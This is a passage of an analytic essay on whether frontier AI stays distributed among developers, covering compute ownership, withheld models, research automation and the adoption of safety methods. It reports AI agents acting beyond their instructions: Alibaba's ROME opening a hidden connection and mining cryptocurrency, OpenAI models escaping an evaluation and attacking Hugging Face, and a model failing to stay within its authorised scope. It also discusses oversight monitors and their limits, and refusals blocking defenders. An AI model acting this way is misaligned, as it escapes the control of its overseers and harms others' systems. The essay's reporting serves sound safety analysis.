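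Pessimists point to the scarcity of computing power. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and the largest developers can outbid everyone else. Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents from October 2026, or roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Long contracts in August 2025 cost about $1.30 to $1.60. These prices aren't strictly comparable, since a buyer in a hurry pays more than one who signs for years, but a developer with a tenth of the leader's revenue can't pay three times last year's rate. Contracts commonly run for five years, so much of the capacity that looks available is already committed. The leaders can also buy out another company's chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

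Owners could also change their behaviour in a crisis. Four of the five hyperscalers develop large AI models themselves, and if one of them believed its own laboratory was about to pull decisively ahead, rental income might stop mattering to it. Government action is a more immediate risk. As of early 2026, American export rules allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, but a change to those rules could end that access even if no owner wanted it to.

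Having few owners would also make it easier to temporarily cut computing power worldwide, an option Buterin wants available. But his version requires that no single party control the cut, and hosting 72% of the chips would give the United States much of that control.

On balance, the optimists seem right about 2026, though the pessimists' concerns about what could go wrong also seem right. Five competing companies renting out computing power could coexist with many capable developers, or just as easily with a closed group of two or three. The ownership index is therefore weak evidence of whether the distributed path is opening or closing, with a likelihood ratio fairly close to one. The leading developers' share of use is a better indicator, because other developers can't train on chips that the leaders have already taken.

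### Which readings would count as closing or opening

The clearest sign that the distributed path is closing would be the five leading developers using more than half of the world's operating AI chips, with their share still rising a year later. The threshold of half is a judgement, but it is defensible because much of the remainder serves adverts, video recommendations and other ordinary business, which would leave well under half for all other AI developers. A stronger warning would be OpenAI and Anthropic together using more than 40%, which they reach around mid-2028 in Epoch's naive scenario.

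The five developers' share of chips sold was 38% at the end of 2025, which is below the threshold. However, that share appears to have grown by about two-fifths during the year, and the same rate of growth in 2026 would take it past half by the end of that year.

If the distributed path were opening, the five developers' share of computing power would stay level or fall for two years, while developers outside the five, in several countries, would rent or buy enough to train competitive models. A fall in the ownership index would count as a sign of opening only if the new owners were followers, neoclouds or public bodies, rather than OpenAI and Anthropic.

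A serious weakness of these measures is that they come out late. Epoch published its estimates of use for December 2025 in September 2026, and a developer that quadruples its computing power every year has almost three times as much after nine months. By late November 2026, Epoch's ownership data still ended with the last quarter of 2025. The limited evidence for 2026 is mixed. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January, which would spread ownership out, while the later surge in TPU shipments probably favours Google. Rental prices are available months before anyone can calculate the shares. If they kept climbing while the leaders signed most of the new contracts, that would be an early sign that followers were losing access.

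## Models withheld from the public and AI used to build AI

Lags and reproduction times compare models that people outside the developer can test, so they miss two ways a lead can grow. The leader can keep its best model inside the company or give it only to selected users, leaving everyone else to compare followers' models with an older one. It can also use its best model to write code, run experiments and design the next model, which would help it get further ahead.

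Delays before release hide part of a lead in points, just as they hide part of a lead in months. If both sides gain r ECI points a year, and the leader and follower hold finished models for d_l and d_f years, the gap between the models they have in-house is

G_internal = G_public + r × (d_l − d_f).

Epoch AI puts the public gap at 8 points. If r is about 15 points a year, the leader's delay is the 114 days between the end of Claude Mythos's training and the release of Claude Fable 5, and the delay for a follower such as Z.ai is a week, then the in-house gap is 12.4 points, about one and a half times the public gap.

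It may be larger than that. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale. These sources are anonymous and gave no measurements, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician working with an unreleased research version of Claude has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models also carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

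### How access narrowed in 2026

The year's run of restricted releases began in April, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Some of those companies warned that the model could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), the White House reportedly stalled Anthropic's plan to give more firms access, and officials cited the shortage of computing power as one important reason.

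The government became formally involved in early June, when President Trump signed an executive order that let federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release if developers volunteered them. Around 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just unveiled. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline.

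On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

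OpenAI said it limited GPT-5.6 Sol in response to a request, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the administration barred the release. An informal request may leave no public order, so a count of government restrictions based on such orders could miss it.

Developers imposed most of the autumn's restrictions themselves. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework. It limited the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers and sold a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Two days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* describes an initial release through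 Google's Fairwind programme, which vets organisations and forbids them to share or resell their access.

General access has widened again since October. Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), although users of the free Gemini app still can't choose it (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and through its API, fifty days after the report that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

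However, OpenAI has kept its strongest hacking tools restricted. In early November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security research, to a few vetted customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Outsiders have verified little of this.

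| Model | Start of restricted access | Who had access | Access for any paying user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Selected defenders | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Customers the US government approved | After the limits ended in late June |
| GPT-6 Astra, full cyber functions | September | A small group of testers | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No outside access | OpenAI staff | None; OpenAI shelved the release |
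| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Vetted partners | 13 October |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Early November | Vetted security teams | None |

These restrictions have mostly delayed access to general-purpose models by weeks, but the restrictions on the most dangerous cyber functions have no announced end. A distributed path could probably survive a two-week delay, which also helps defenders. An indefinite restriction is harder to judge, because it protects the public from misuse but leaves a few companies and their chosen customers with abilities that nobody else can buy.

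### Counting the days and the capabilities

The simplest measure of withholding is the number of days between a developer's first internal use of a model and its general release. General release should mean that any paying customer can use the model, since a rival developer or a hospital can benefit without a free version.

The end date is easy to find, but the start date usually isn't. Google's dates for Argon give 13 days, counted from the first restricted access, but its engineers may well have used the model earlier. SemiAnalysis's estimates for Mythos and GPT-4 start from the end of training. These figures aren't comparable enough to put on one trend line, because a company could appear to speed up its releases only because a different start date was reported. The measure requires developers to state when staff first used a model for ordinary work.

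Shelved models also distort the average delay before release. If a company releases two models after 30 and 50 days and shelves a third, the average for released models is 40 days whether the third has been waiting for a month or a year. The company can therefore improve its record by never releasing its most dangerous model. A median that ranks the shelved model last gives 50 days, and it can be calculated as long as the company releases more than half of its models.

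Delay also says nothing about what a company removed before release. A complementary measure is the share of top capabilities open to any paying user:

A = (fields in which a model on general sale matches the best known model) / (fields examined).

A rough count for late November 2026 could cover four fields. The best known models for programming and office work are on general sale. In hacking and mathematics, developers have described results from models that ordinary customers can't use, so A is about one half.

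This figure is fragile because adding biology or splitting programming in two would change it, and because it counts only models known to exist. If Mills's sources are right about the strength of the unreleased models, the true share may be close to zero. The figure also ignores price, although price doesn't seem to be a serious barrier yet. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and Argon's introductory prices are a quarter of those.

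Government pressure could make both measures less reliable. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that nothing requires a company to tell the government about a dangerous ability it has found. After the June ban, executives might hesitate to report one. A long internal delay would then go unrecorded in the cases that matter most.

### OpenAI's internal figures

OpenAI published a more direct kind of evidence on 22 November. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist proposes that developers compare models by log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

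log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Pachocki measures this on the base model, before the further training that turns it into a product, and gives figures for past models and for one that OpenAI has not released.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, fitted a trend to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The paper plots the internal model but leaves it out of the fit.

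An outsider can use figures like these to convert an internal lead into time, though the result depends on how fast the company is progressing. If an internal model were 0.03 below the best released one, that gap would equal sixteen months of progress at the old rate and a little over two months at the new rate.

Pachocki also gives reasons to think small differences matter. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises which abilities he says appeared at each level. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in steps. Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. After OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions began arriving one after another. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 and says OpenAI doesn't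 know what they will be.

Log-perplexity can seriously understate progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thezvi sees little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the recent bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it's possible, and OpenAI admits that its test dataset is small.

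Different companies also divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores aren't comparable. The figures can still track how far one company's internal models are ahead of its released ones. thezvi sees a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model, which agrees with what Mills's sources told her and adds numerical evidence.

### How much of the research AI does

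A withheld model adds most to its developer's lead if it speeds up work on the next model. Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the share could be inflated if they rate work like their own too highly. A change in the rating models could also shift the share even if the research stayed the same, though it would be surprising if that explained a rise of this size.

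A large share of the work doesn't translate into an equally large increase in speed. If AI takes over a fraction a of the work and does that part v times as fast, and the remaining work has to wait its turn, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / v).

If Claude does 26% of the work (a = 0.26) and is three times as fast as the staff, research goes 1.21 times as fast. If Claude's part took no time at all, the speedup S would be only 1.35. Doubling the pace would require AI to take over at least half of the work. The formula underestimates the speedup where tasks can run in parallel, and AI may also do extra experiments that nobody would otherwise have done. Even so, it explains how the index could rise so steeply without research speeding up as much.

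Anthropic's own evidence fits this. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. That finding also comes from the developer, but a company that was accelerating and wanted to impress investors would have had some reason to say so.

OpenAI's evidence supports the same conclusion. The company attributes the steep improvement in log-perplexity mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Pachocki thinks this could change "as soon as 2027", when AI could quickly find many simple improvements to training that people had overlooked, as it did in mathematics.

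Google reports that Argon increased the code its AI agents submitted internally by more than 35% and cut the number of changes engineers had to undo by nearly a third. This is weaker evidence about AI research, because most of Google's code has little to do with training models, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress.

Tom Cunningham of METR and his co-authors judge that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. One way to make that precise is to let φ be the further improvement that AI contributes after an initial improvement of one unit. The total is

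1 + φ + φ² + … = 1 / (1 − φ), if φ is below 1.

At φ = 0.5, every improvement that people make eventually doubles in size and then stops growing. Progress would sustain itself only at φ = 1 or more. A leader can therefore gain a lot from automation well before progress sustains itself, and Cunningham's judgement doesn't rule out a widening lead.

### A lead that compounds

Suppose the frontier and its followers both gain 15 ECI points a year, and AI then multiplies only the leader's rate by m. After t years the gap is

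G(t) = G₀ + (m − 1) × 15 × t.

If m is 2, the gap would grow by 15 points in a year, from today's 8 points to 23.

The lag in months would start growing much later. At 15 points a year, an 8-point gap corresponds to a lag of 6.4 months. For the next 6.4 months, followers would be passing through levels that the leader had reached at the old speed, so their lag wouldn't change. It would then grow by half a month every month, reaching 9.2 months at the end of the year. After about five months the gap would pass the 14-point level that counts as closing, but the lag would take almost eighteen months to pass its twelve-month level. The gap in points is therefore a better measure than the lag for anyone who expects AI to accelerate the leader.

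This version assumes that AI's help stays constant. If better models help more, the lead compounds. Let x be the points the leader has gained since the start, and suppose that every 15 points add another 100% of the original rate. Then

dx/dt = 15 × (1 + x/15), so x(t) = 15 × (eᵗ − 1).

The leader gains 26 points in the first year, fewer than with an immediate doubling. By the end of the second year it has gained 96, while followers have gained 30. The second-year figure is only illustrative, since nobody has evidence that the relation holds that far, but it shows why an acceleration that looks modest for a year could still be important.

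One good reason to expect less than this is that followers can automate their research too, partly by renting the leader's own models. If they got the same doubling six months after the leader, the gap would widen by 7.5 points, from 8 to 15.5, and then stop growing. That would still put it past the closing threshold. If everyone got the doubling at once, the gap would stay at 8 points but the lag would eventually fall to 3.2 months, which would make followers seem to be catching up when they weren't.

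This makes access to research models especially valuable. A developer outside the leading group can pay for GPT-6.2 Astra and use it to write code and plan experiments, but it can't use a model that OpenAI keeps for its own staff. If a withheld model speeds up research, only the leader benefits for as long as it withholds the model.

Computing power is the other limit, because experiments need chips no matter how many AI researchers there are to design the experiments. If research effort and computing power contribute equally to progress, with the rate proportional to √(effort × computing power), a company with a fixed number of chips needs four times the effort to double its pace. Companies also can't buy as many chips as they like. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 means 12 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, growth in that capacity will slow from threefold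 a year to about 2.5-fold.

Chip supply limits every developer. A shortage could slow the leaders, because the AI that does their research runs on the same chips they use for training and serving customers. It could slow followers more, because leaders can outbid them for chips. On present evidence, research automation has probably widened the lead a little and hasn't doubled any developer's pace. The assumption most likely to be wrong is that followers will go a whole year without the same AI help.

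### Whether governments will allow open release

All this assumes that the leader decides what to withhold. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects governments to decide instead. His *Locked Down* argues that states have always taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on violence and will do the same with AI.

Leicht's argument starts with the US government's decision to accept the release of Fable 5 only after Anthropic had explained the filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. A developer can't offer that assurance for an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away. He expects officials then to apply the same reasoning to closed models, asking whether a rival could distil one through its public interface, whether a paying customer could get around the filters, and whether a thief could steal it from a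 poorly guarded data centre. Companies can honestly answer only that these things are unlikely or would take time, and he doesn't think that will satisfy an intelligence official.

He also thinks governments could make such control last. AI depends on large data centres and on investment that is vulnerable to government decisions, and a state could use advanced AI to monitor chips and other developers. In his account, controls begin as overreach and shrink after protests, but part of them remains each time. The June restrictions fit this pattern well, since the ban lasted weeks but the process for examining models before release remained. Officials could delay a release without banning it by taking longer over the tests.

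Releases since June are also evidence against his view. Google and OpenAI have both released new frontier models to paying customers, and GLM-5.3 became available for download in August, although Anthropic considers its hacking ability comparable to that of Mythos Preview. He expected the government not to tolerate the open release of such a model, but so far it has.

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the US government can't stop their release by regulating American companies. Leicht expects it to use procurement rules and pressure on the cloud companies that host the models. This could limit use of the largest models, because few people have enough chips to run them themselves. It would not affect users in other countries who rent from non-American hosts, or anyone who has already saved a copy.

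Another objection is that strict licensing could hold back American companies in their competition with China, a risk that even some supporters of regulation acknowledge. The investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, dismiss most of the feared harms as hypothetical. But Sacks has conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos are "more on the real side", which suggests that resistance may weaken once a danger is visible.

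Checks on release also don't cover a company's use of its own models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some of the most serious future risks may come from this internal use, and the attack on Hugging Face is an example. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the companies reserve future frontier models for themselves, as some researchers want, a government that only examines releases would have fewer models to examine as the danger grew.

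Leicht dislikes the future he predicts. He would accept a good deal more misuse to let more of the world share in the technology. He wants Congress to pass a law soon and independent organisations to test models, so that intelligence agencies can't claim to be the only competent judges. He also suggests research into removing dangerous abilities from open-weight models so that users can't easily restore them.

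His forecast seems strongest for new American frontier models, which a few companies produce and the government can easily reach. It is much weaker for older capabilities. Toner argues that these need less computing power every year, so a government would have to watch more and more people to contain them. The most likely result is a longer delay before open release rather than a permanent ban. That would give defenders more time, but also give the leading companies more time alone with their best models.

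### Levels to watch

The path could reasonably be treated as opening if models reach general release within about 30 days of first internal use and at least three-quarters of top capabilities are open to any paying user. Thirty days is the longest examination that the June order allows. Both readings should hold for a year and include the models that are best at AI research. Reports of similar gains from automation at several developers would be a further good sign, since shared gains don't widen the gap.

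The distributed path would be closing if leading developers routinely withheld their best models from the public for more than six months, because they might then have used each new model privately for about as long as followers take to match a public one. It would be a stronger warning if one developer doubled its pace and sustained it, outsiders confirmed this, and no rival matched it within six months. A government order blocking an open-weight release would also be a stronger warning if it stayed in force for a year.

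The current readings are mixed. Argon's 13 days would be well within the opening level if Google's staff had not used the model much earlier, but the share of top capabilities on general sale is at best about half. The greatest weakness is still the lack of internal data. thezvi has called on Anthropic, Google and the other leading developers to publish their log-perplexity figures as OpenAI did. They would give up less by disclosing dates of first internal use, which would help competitors very little.

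## How widely safety methods are adopted

Disclosing internal data is one of many practices that could make AI safer, but each helps a distributed path only to the extent that developers adopt it. If one actor were securing the outcome, only that actor's precautions would matter. When ten developers have comparable models, a criminal can pick the least protected one, and an accident can start at the company that monitors its systems least. Followers' safety practices therefore matter more as their models approach the frontier.

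### Measuring adoption

Three measures are useful: the share of developers that use a method, the share of model use that it covers, and the delay between a leader adopting it and a follower doing the same. For n developers, let x_i be 1 if developer i uses the method and 0 if it doesn't, and let u_i be that developer's share of all model use. Then

share of developers = (1/n) × Σ x_i,

share of use = Σ u_i × x_i,

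and a follower that adopts the method at time t_i, after the first developer did so at t₁, has an adoption delay of

W_i = t_i − t₁.

Developers that haven't adopted the method have no delay to measure yet, so a median that ranks them last is safest, as with shelved models. The delay is most informative when compared with the capability lag. If a follower matches the leader's models after L months and adopts the leader's safety method after W months, the follower's safety practice is W − L months behind its capability.

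None of these measures captures the danger from the weakest developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers have models able to help with a certain cyberattack. Five of them, with 80% of all use, adopt a safeguard that blocks 99% of harmful requests. The others have 4% of use each. Four of those block 90% of harmful requests and the last blocks none. If attackers chose models the way ordinary users do, the share of harmful requests that succeed would be

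0.80 × 1% + 0.16 × 10% + 0.04 × 100% = 6.4%.

But an attacker who tries several models will end up using the last developer's, where every request succeeds. If the four middling developers improved to 99%, the average would fall to about 5%, but this attacker's requests would all still succeed.

The developer with the weakest safeguards matters only if its model is good enough for the attack. A careless company with a two-year-old model adds little danger, so reproduction times and adoption delays should be read together. The share of use covered by safety methods also matters, because many people who misuse AI are impulsive and will try only the chatbot they already have.

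### What nine developers do

The most useful regular survey is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the developers answered. The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table combines it with the list of signatories to the EU's code of practice, taken in September 2026 from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

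| Developer | Score (maximum 4.3) | Published safety policy | Named outside testers before release | Monitoring of internal use | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Promised | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | In operation | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Conditional | Signed |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Promised risk reports | Not signed |
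| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | No | No public plan | Not signed |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | No public plan | Not signed |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.65 | Yes | No | No public plan | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | No public plan | Not signed |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No | No public plan | Signed |

The top three developers average 2.3. The four developers without a published policy average 0.6, and all four release open-weight models. Of the eight developers that also appeared in the December 2025 edition, four scored lower this time and only Meta scored higher. The lower scores are weak evidence that practice got worse, because the institute had added indicators on military use and past incidents.

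The scores also mix technical testing with governance and transparency, so they don't certify how safely a model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out. A secretive developer may be more careful than its grade suggests. The index also leaves out Moonshot, whose Kimi models led the open-weight field in late 2026.

Nobody publishes a good breakdown of model use by developer, but Epoch AI's estimates of computing power are a rough substitute. Epoch has estimated chip use for five of the nine developers, the same five that have published policies. The four with named outside testers account for 90% of that group's computing power. Adoption looks much higher by this measure than by a count of developers, which gives four or five out of nine, but only because the measure leaves out the companies whose models criminals can download.

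### Published safety policies

A frontier safety policy sets out which abilities a developer would consider dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found detailed policies at three (19%) of the sixteen companies that had made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul that May. METR's December 2025 update, published under the same title, found policies at twelve (60%) of the twenty companies that had made the commitments by then.

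Among the nine developers in the index, the median delay behind Anthropic is about 17 months, since the fifth to publish a safety policy did so in February 2025. The other four had still not published one by June 2026, 33 months after Anthropic did, although two of them, Z.ai and Mistral, had made the Seoul commitments. Z.ai trails the frontier in cyber capability by four to seven months, so its delay in publishing a safety policy is more than two years longer than its delay in capability.

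The policies also vary in content. All twelve in METR's comparison describe safeguards for deployed models and some form of oversight. Only eight specify when the company would stop developing a model, and only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. A developer that skips that step may conclude that a model is safe only because its testers did not try hard enough to make it do something dangerous.

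Five of the nine developers have published a policy and five have signed at least the safety chapter of the EU code, but only four have done both. Meta has a policy but declined to sign (Kroet, 2025). Mistral signed without having published a policy, though it may have shown regulators unpublished documents. The total of 21 signatories for the full code is not very informative, because the safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which most signatories don't make.

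### Testing by outsiders

Outside testers can catch a developer breaking the promises in its published policy. Four of the nine developers named outside groups that had tested their flagship models before release. OpenAI's testers included the British and American government institutes, and Meta's included eight companies and non-profits. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards, which show more of what a model can do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind allowed at most two to three weeks of continuous access.

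None of the nine developers met the stricter standard of reporting an independent review of its safety evaluations, in which outsiders check the developer's data and interpretation of the results. Some outside testers also depend on the developer for payment. OpenAI acknowledged that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, so that testing came too late to protect the company from the model during that period.

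The delay is long here too. METR's *Featured Research* lists work with OpenAI and Anthropic on GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, but labels METR's tests of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models "No company involvement". Open weights have the advantage that anyone can test the model without permission, but those tests usually come after release, when nobody can recall a dangerous model.

Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5. With GLM-5.3, in August 2026, it gave selected security partners early access and held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, Axios reported. Measured from March 2023, the delay in adopting outside testing was 41 months, but Z.ai took only four months to copy a leader's response to dangerous cyber capability, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April 2026.

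The four-month figure is the most encouraging measurement in this area, but it should be discounted somewhat because Z.ai chose the partners and announced the two-week limit in advance. This suggests the tests were meant to improve the release rather than to decide whether it should happen. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organisations register to use their most capable hacking models.

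### Misuse safeguards and open weights

Two independent tests of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, seem to conflict on whether Z.ai had adopted any misuse safeguards. CAISI gave the model 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and the model refused most of them. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the model refused none of its offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

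The kind of task probably explains the difference. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to build working attacks in ten multi-step tasks, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused either. The model refuses openly malicious requests but helps with the same work when the request looks like ordinary security research. In biology, it answered more sensitive questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. A yes-or-no count of adopters would therefore overstate or understate Z.ai's adoption of safety methods, depending on the test.

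Refusals can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models after American models declined to help. A good measure of safeguards would count both how often a model refuses attackers and how often it helps defenders.

The larger problem is what happens after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers use defence in depth, combining safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does limited damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of three layers misses 10% of harmful requests and that they fail independently. Together they miss

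0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

With open weights, the developer controls only the training layer, so 10% of harmful requests get through even before anyone tampers with that layer. Real layers tend to fail on the same requests, so three of them protect less well than multiplying their failure rates suggests, but losing two is still serious.

| Safeguard | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|
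| Filters on requests and answers | Work only where whoever runs the model chooses to use them |
| Identity checks, usage limits and bans | Work only on hosted services |
| Fixes for newly found weaknesses | Reach new versions, while old copies stay as they were |
| Trained refusals | Last until a user removes them |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Lasts longer, though a skilled user may be able to teach the model what it lacks |
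| Testing before release | The findings remain valid and can warn defenders |

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only by prompting it, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The most durable safeguards are those a developer applies before publishing the weights, including the decision not to publish them. Closed models have weaknesses too, but their developers can fix them for every user at once.

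Others besides the developer can add some protection back to an open-weight model. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* explains that an organisation that runs GLM-5.2 itself also takes over access control, logging and monitoring. Most people will use the largest open-weight models through a hosting company, which could run filters like Shieldstral for all its customers. Hosts should therefore count as adopters alongside developers. As with developers, an attacker needs to find only one host that doesn't check.

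### Monitoring what models think and do

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives developers a chance to notice that a model is about to do something harmful. OpenAI has the most concrete system for monitoring this. A second model reviews the internal coding agents' full conversations, including their reasoning and tool use, and alerts the company to anything that breaks its rules or departs from what the user wanted.

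Anthropic has promised an "eyes on everything" approach to internal AI development once its models can automate research in key fields. Google DeepMind says it will monitor reasoning in high-risk uses if a risk assessment calls for it. Meta promises to assess the risks of internal use, partly through monitoring, and to report them to the authorities where appropriate. Z.ai has no public plan, but told the Future of Life Institute that it keeps logs for at least 30 days, analyses all internal use for abnormal activity and monitors suspicious outputs live.

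The share of developers therefore ranges from one in nine to five in nine, depending on what counts as adoption. Only OpenAI has publicly described a working system. Including Z.ai's private claim brings the count to two, and including developers that have only made promises brings it to five. If Z.ai's claim is accurate, a follower is already doing something that two of the leaders have only promised, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

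An incident at Alibaba shows why followers need to monitor their models. During a routine training run, an agent called ROME probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency, all without being told to. The company's firewall raised the alarm before the research team noticed. ROME had only 30 billion parameters, so this kind of behaviour isn't confined to frontier models.

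Accidents differ from misuse because every developer adds its own risk, whether or not an attacker goes looking for it. If developer i has a probability q_i of a serious accident in a year, and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_n).

In an invented example, five careful developers each carry a 1% risk and four careless ones each carry a 10% risk, for a total risk of about 38%. Eliminating the risk at all five careful developers would reduce the total only to 34%, while halving it at the four careless ones would reduce the total to 23%. After a certain point, helping careless developers adopt an existing safety method reduces the total risk more than improving that method at the careful ones.

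Some of the index's reviewers doubt that monitoring deserves this much weight. One doesn't trust a model's written reasoning to show how it reached its answer, and another objects that "detection is not prevention". OpenAI's record gives the second objection some support, since its agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face in July. Measures of adoption don't show whether a method works.

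### How adoption reverses

A developer can also abandon a method it has adopted. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, adopted in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pledges.

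A count of policies would not show that four companies weakened their pledges. METR's comparison, which predates Anthropic's change, credits eight policies with conditions for halting development, including those of all four companies. The index's reviewers examined the same version of OpenAI's framework as METR and objected that it lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor behaves differently. METR recorded that the condition was in the text, while the reviewers judged whether it would bind OpenAI. The other four of the eight policies belong to Magic, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia, none of which leads the frontier.

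Conditional pledges make the weakest-developer problem worse. If each leader will hold back only when its rivals do, a single holdout releases all of them from their pledges. There is still a reasonable case for replacing unconditional pledges with conditional ones. On a distributed path, a leader that pauses alone delays a dangerous capability only until a follower reaches it, perhaps six months later, and gives up its influence in the meantime. The company might also never keep an unconditional pledge. These are good reasons to want a shared commitment, but they don't make a conditional pledge equivalent to an unconditional one.

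Companies also revise their policies so often that old measurements of adoption go out of date. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more since February 2026. Any measure of adoption should record which version of a policy it used.

Developers sometimes stop using a safety method without changing their policy. Anthropic ran controlled trials of how much Claude Opus 4.6 could help people with dangerous biology, but didn't repeat them for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has reported no such trial since GPT-5. A developer may have good reasons to skip an expensive trial for a minor update, but a 2025 record listing the method as adopted would now be out of date.

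In September 2026, by contrast, companies made voluntary commitments to more oversight. Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work within the company, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI had pledged to match it. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a way for them to police themselves. All six already had safety policies. Five were the developers in the index that had them, and the sixth was Nvidia. The accord could make existing practice more thorough, but it added no new adopters.

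### Promises and binding duties

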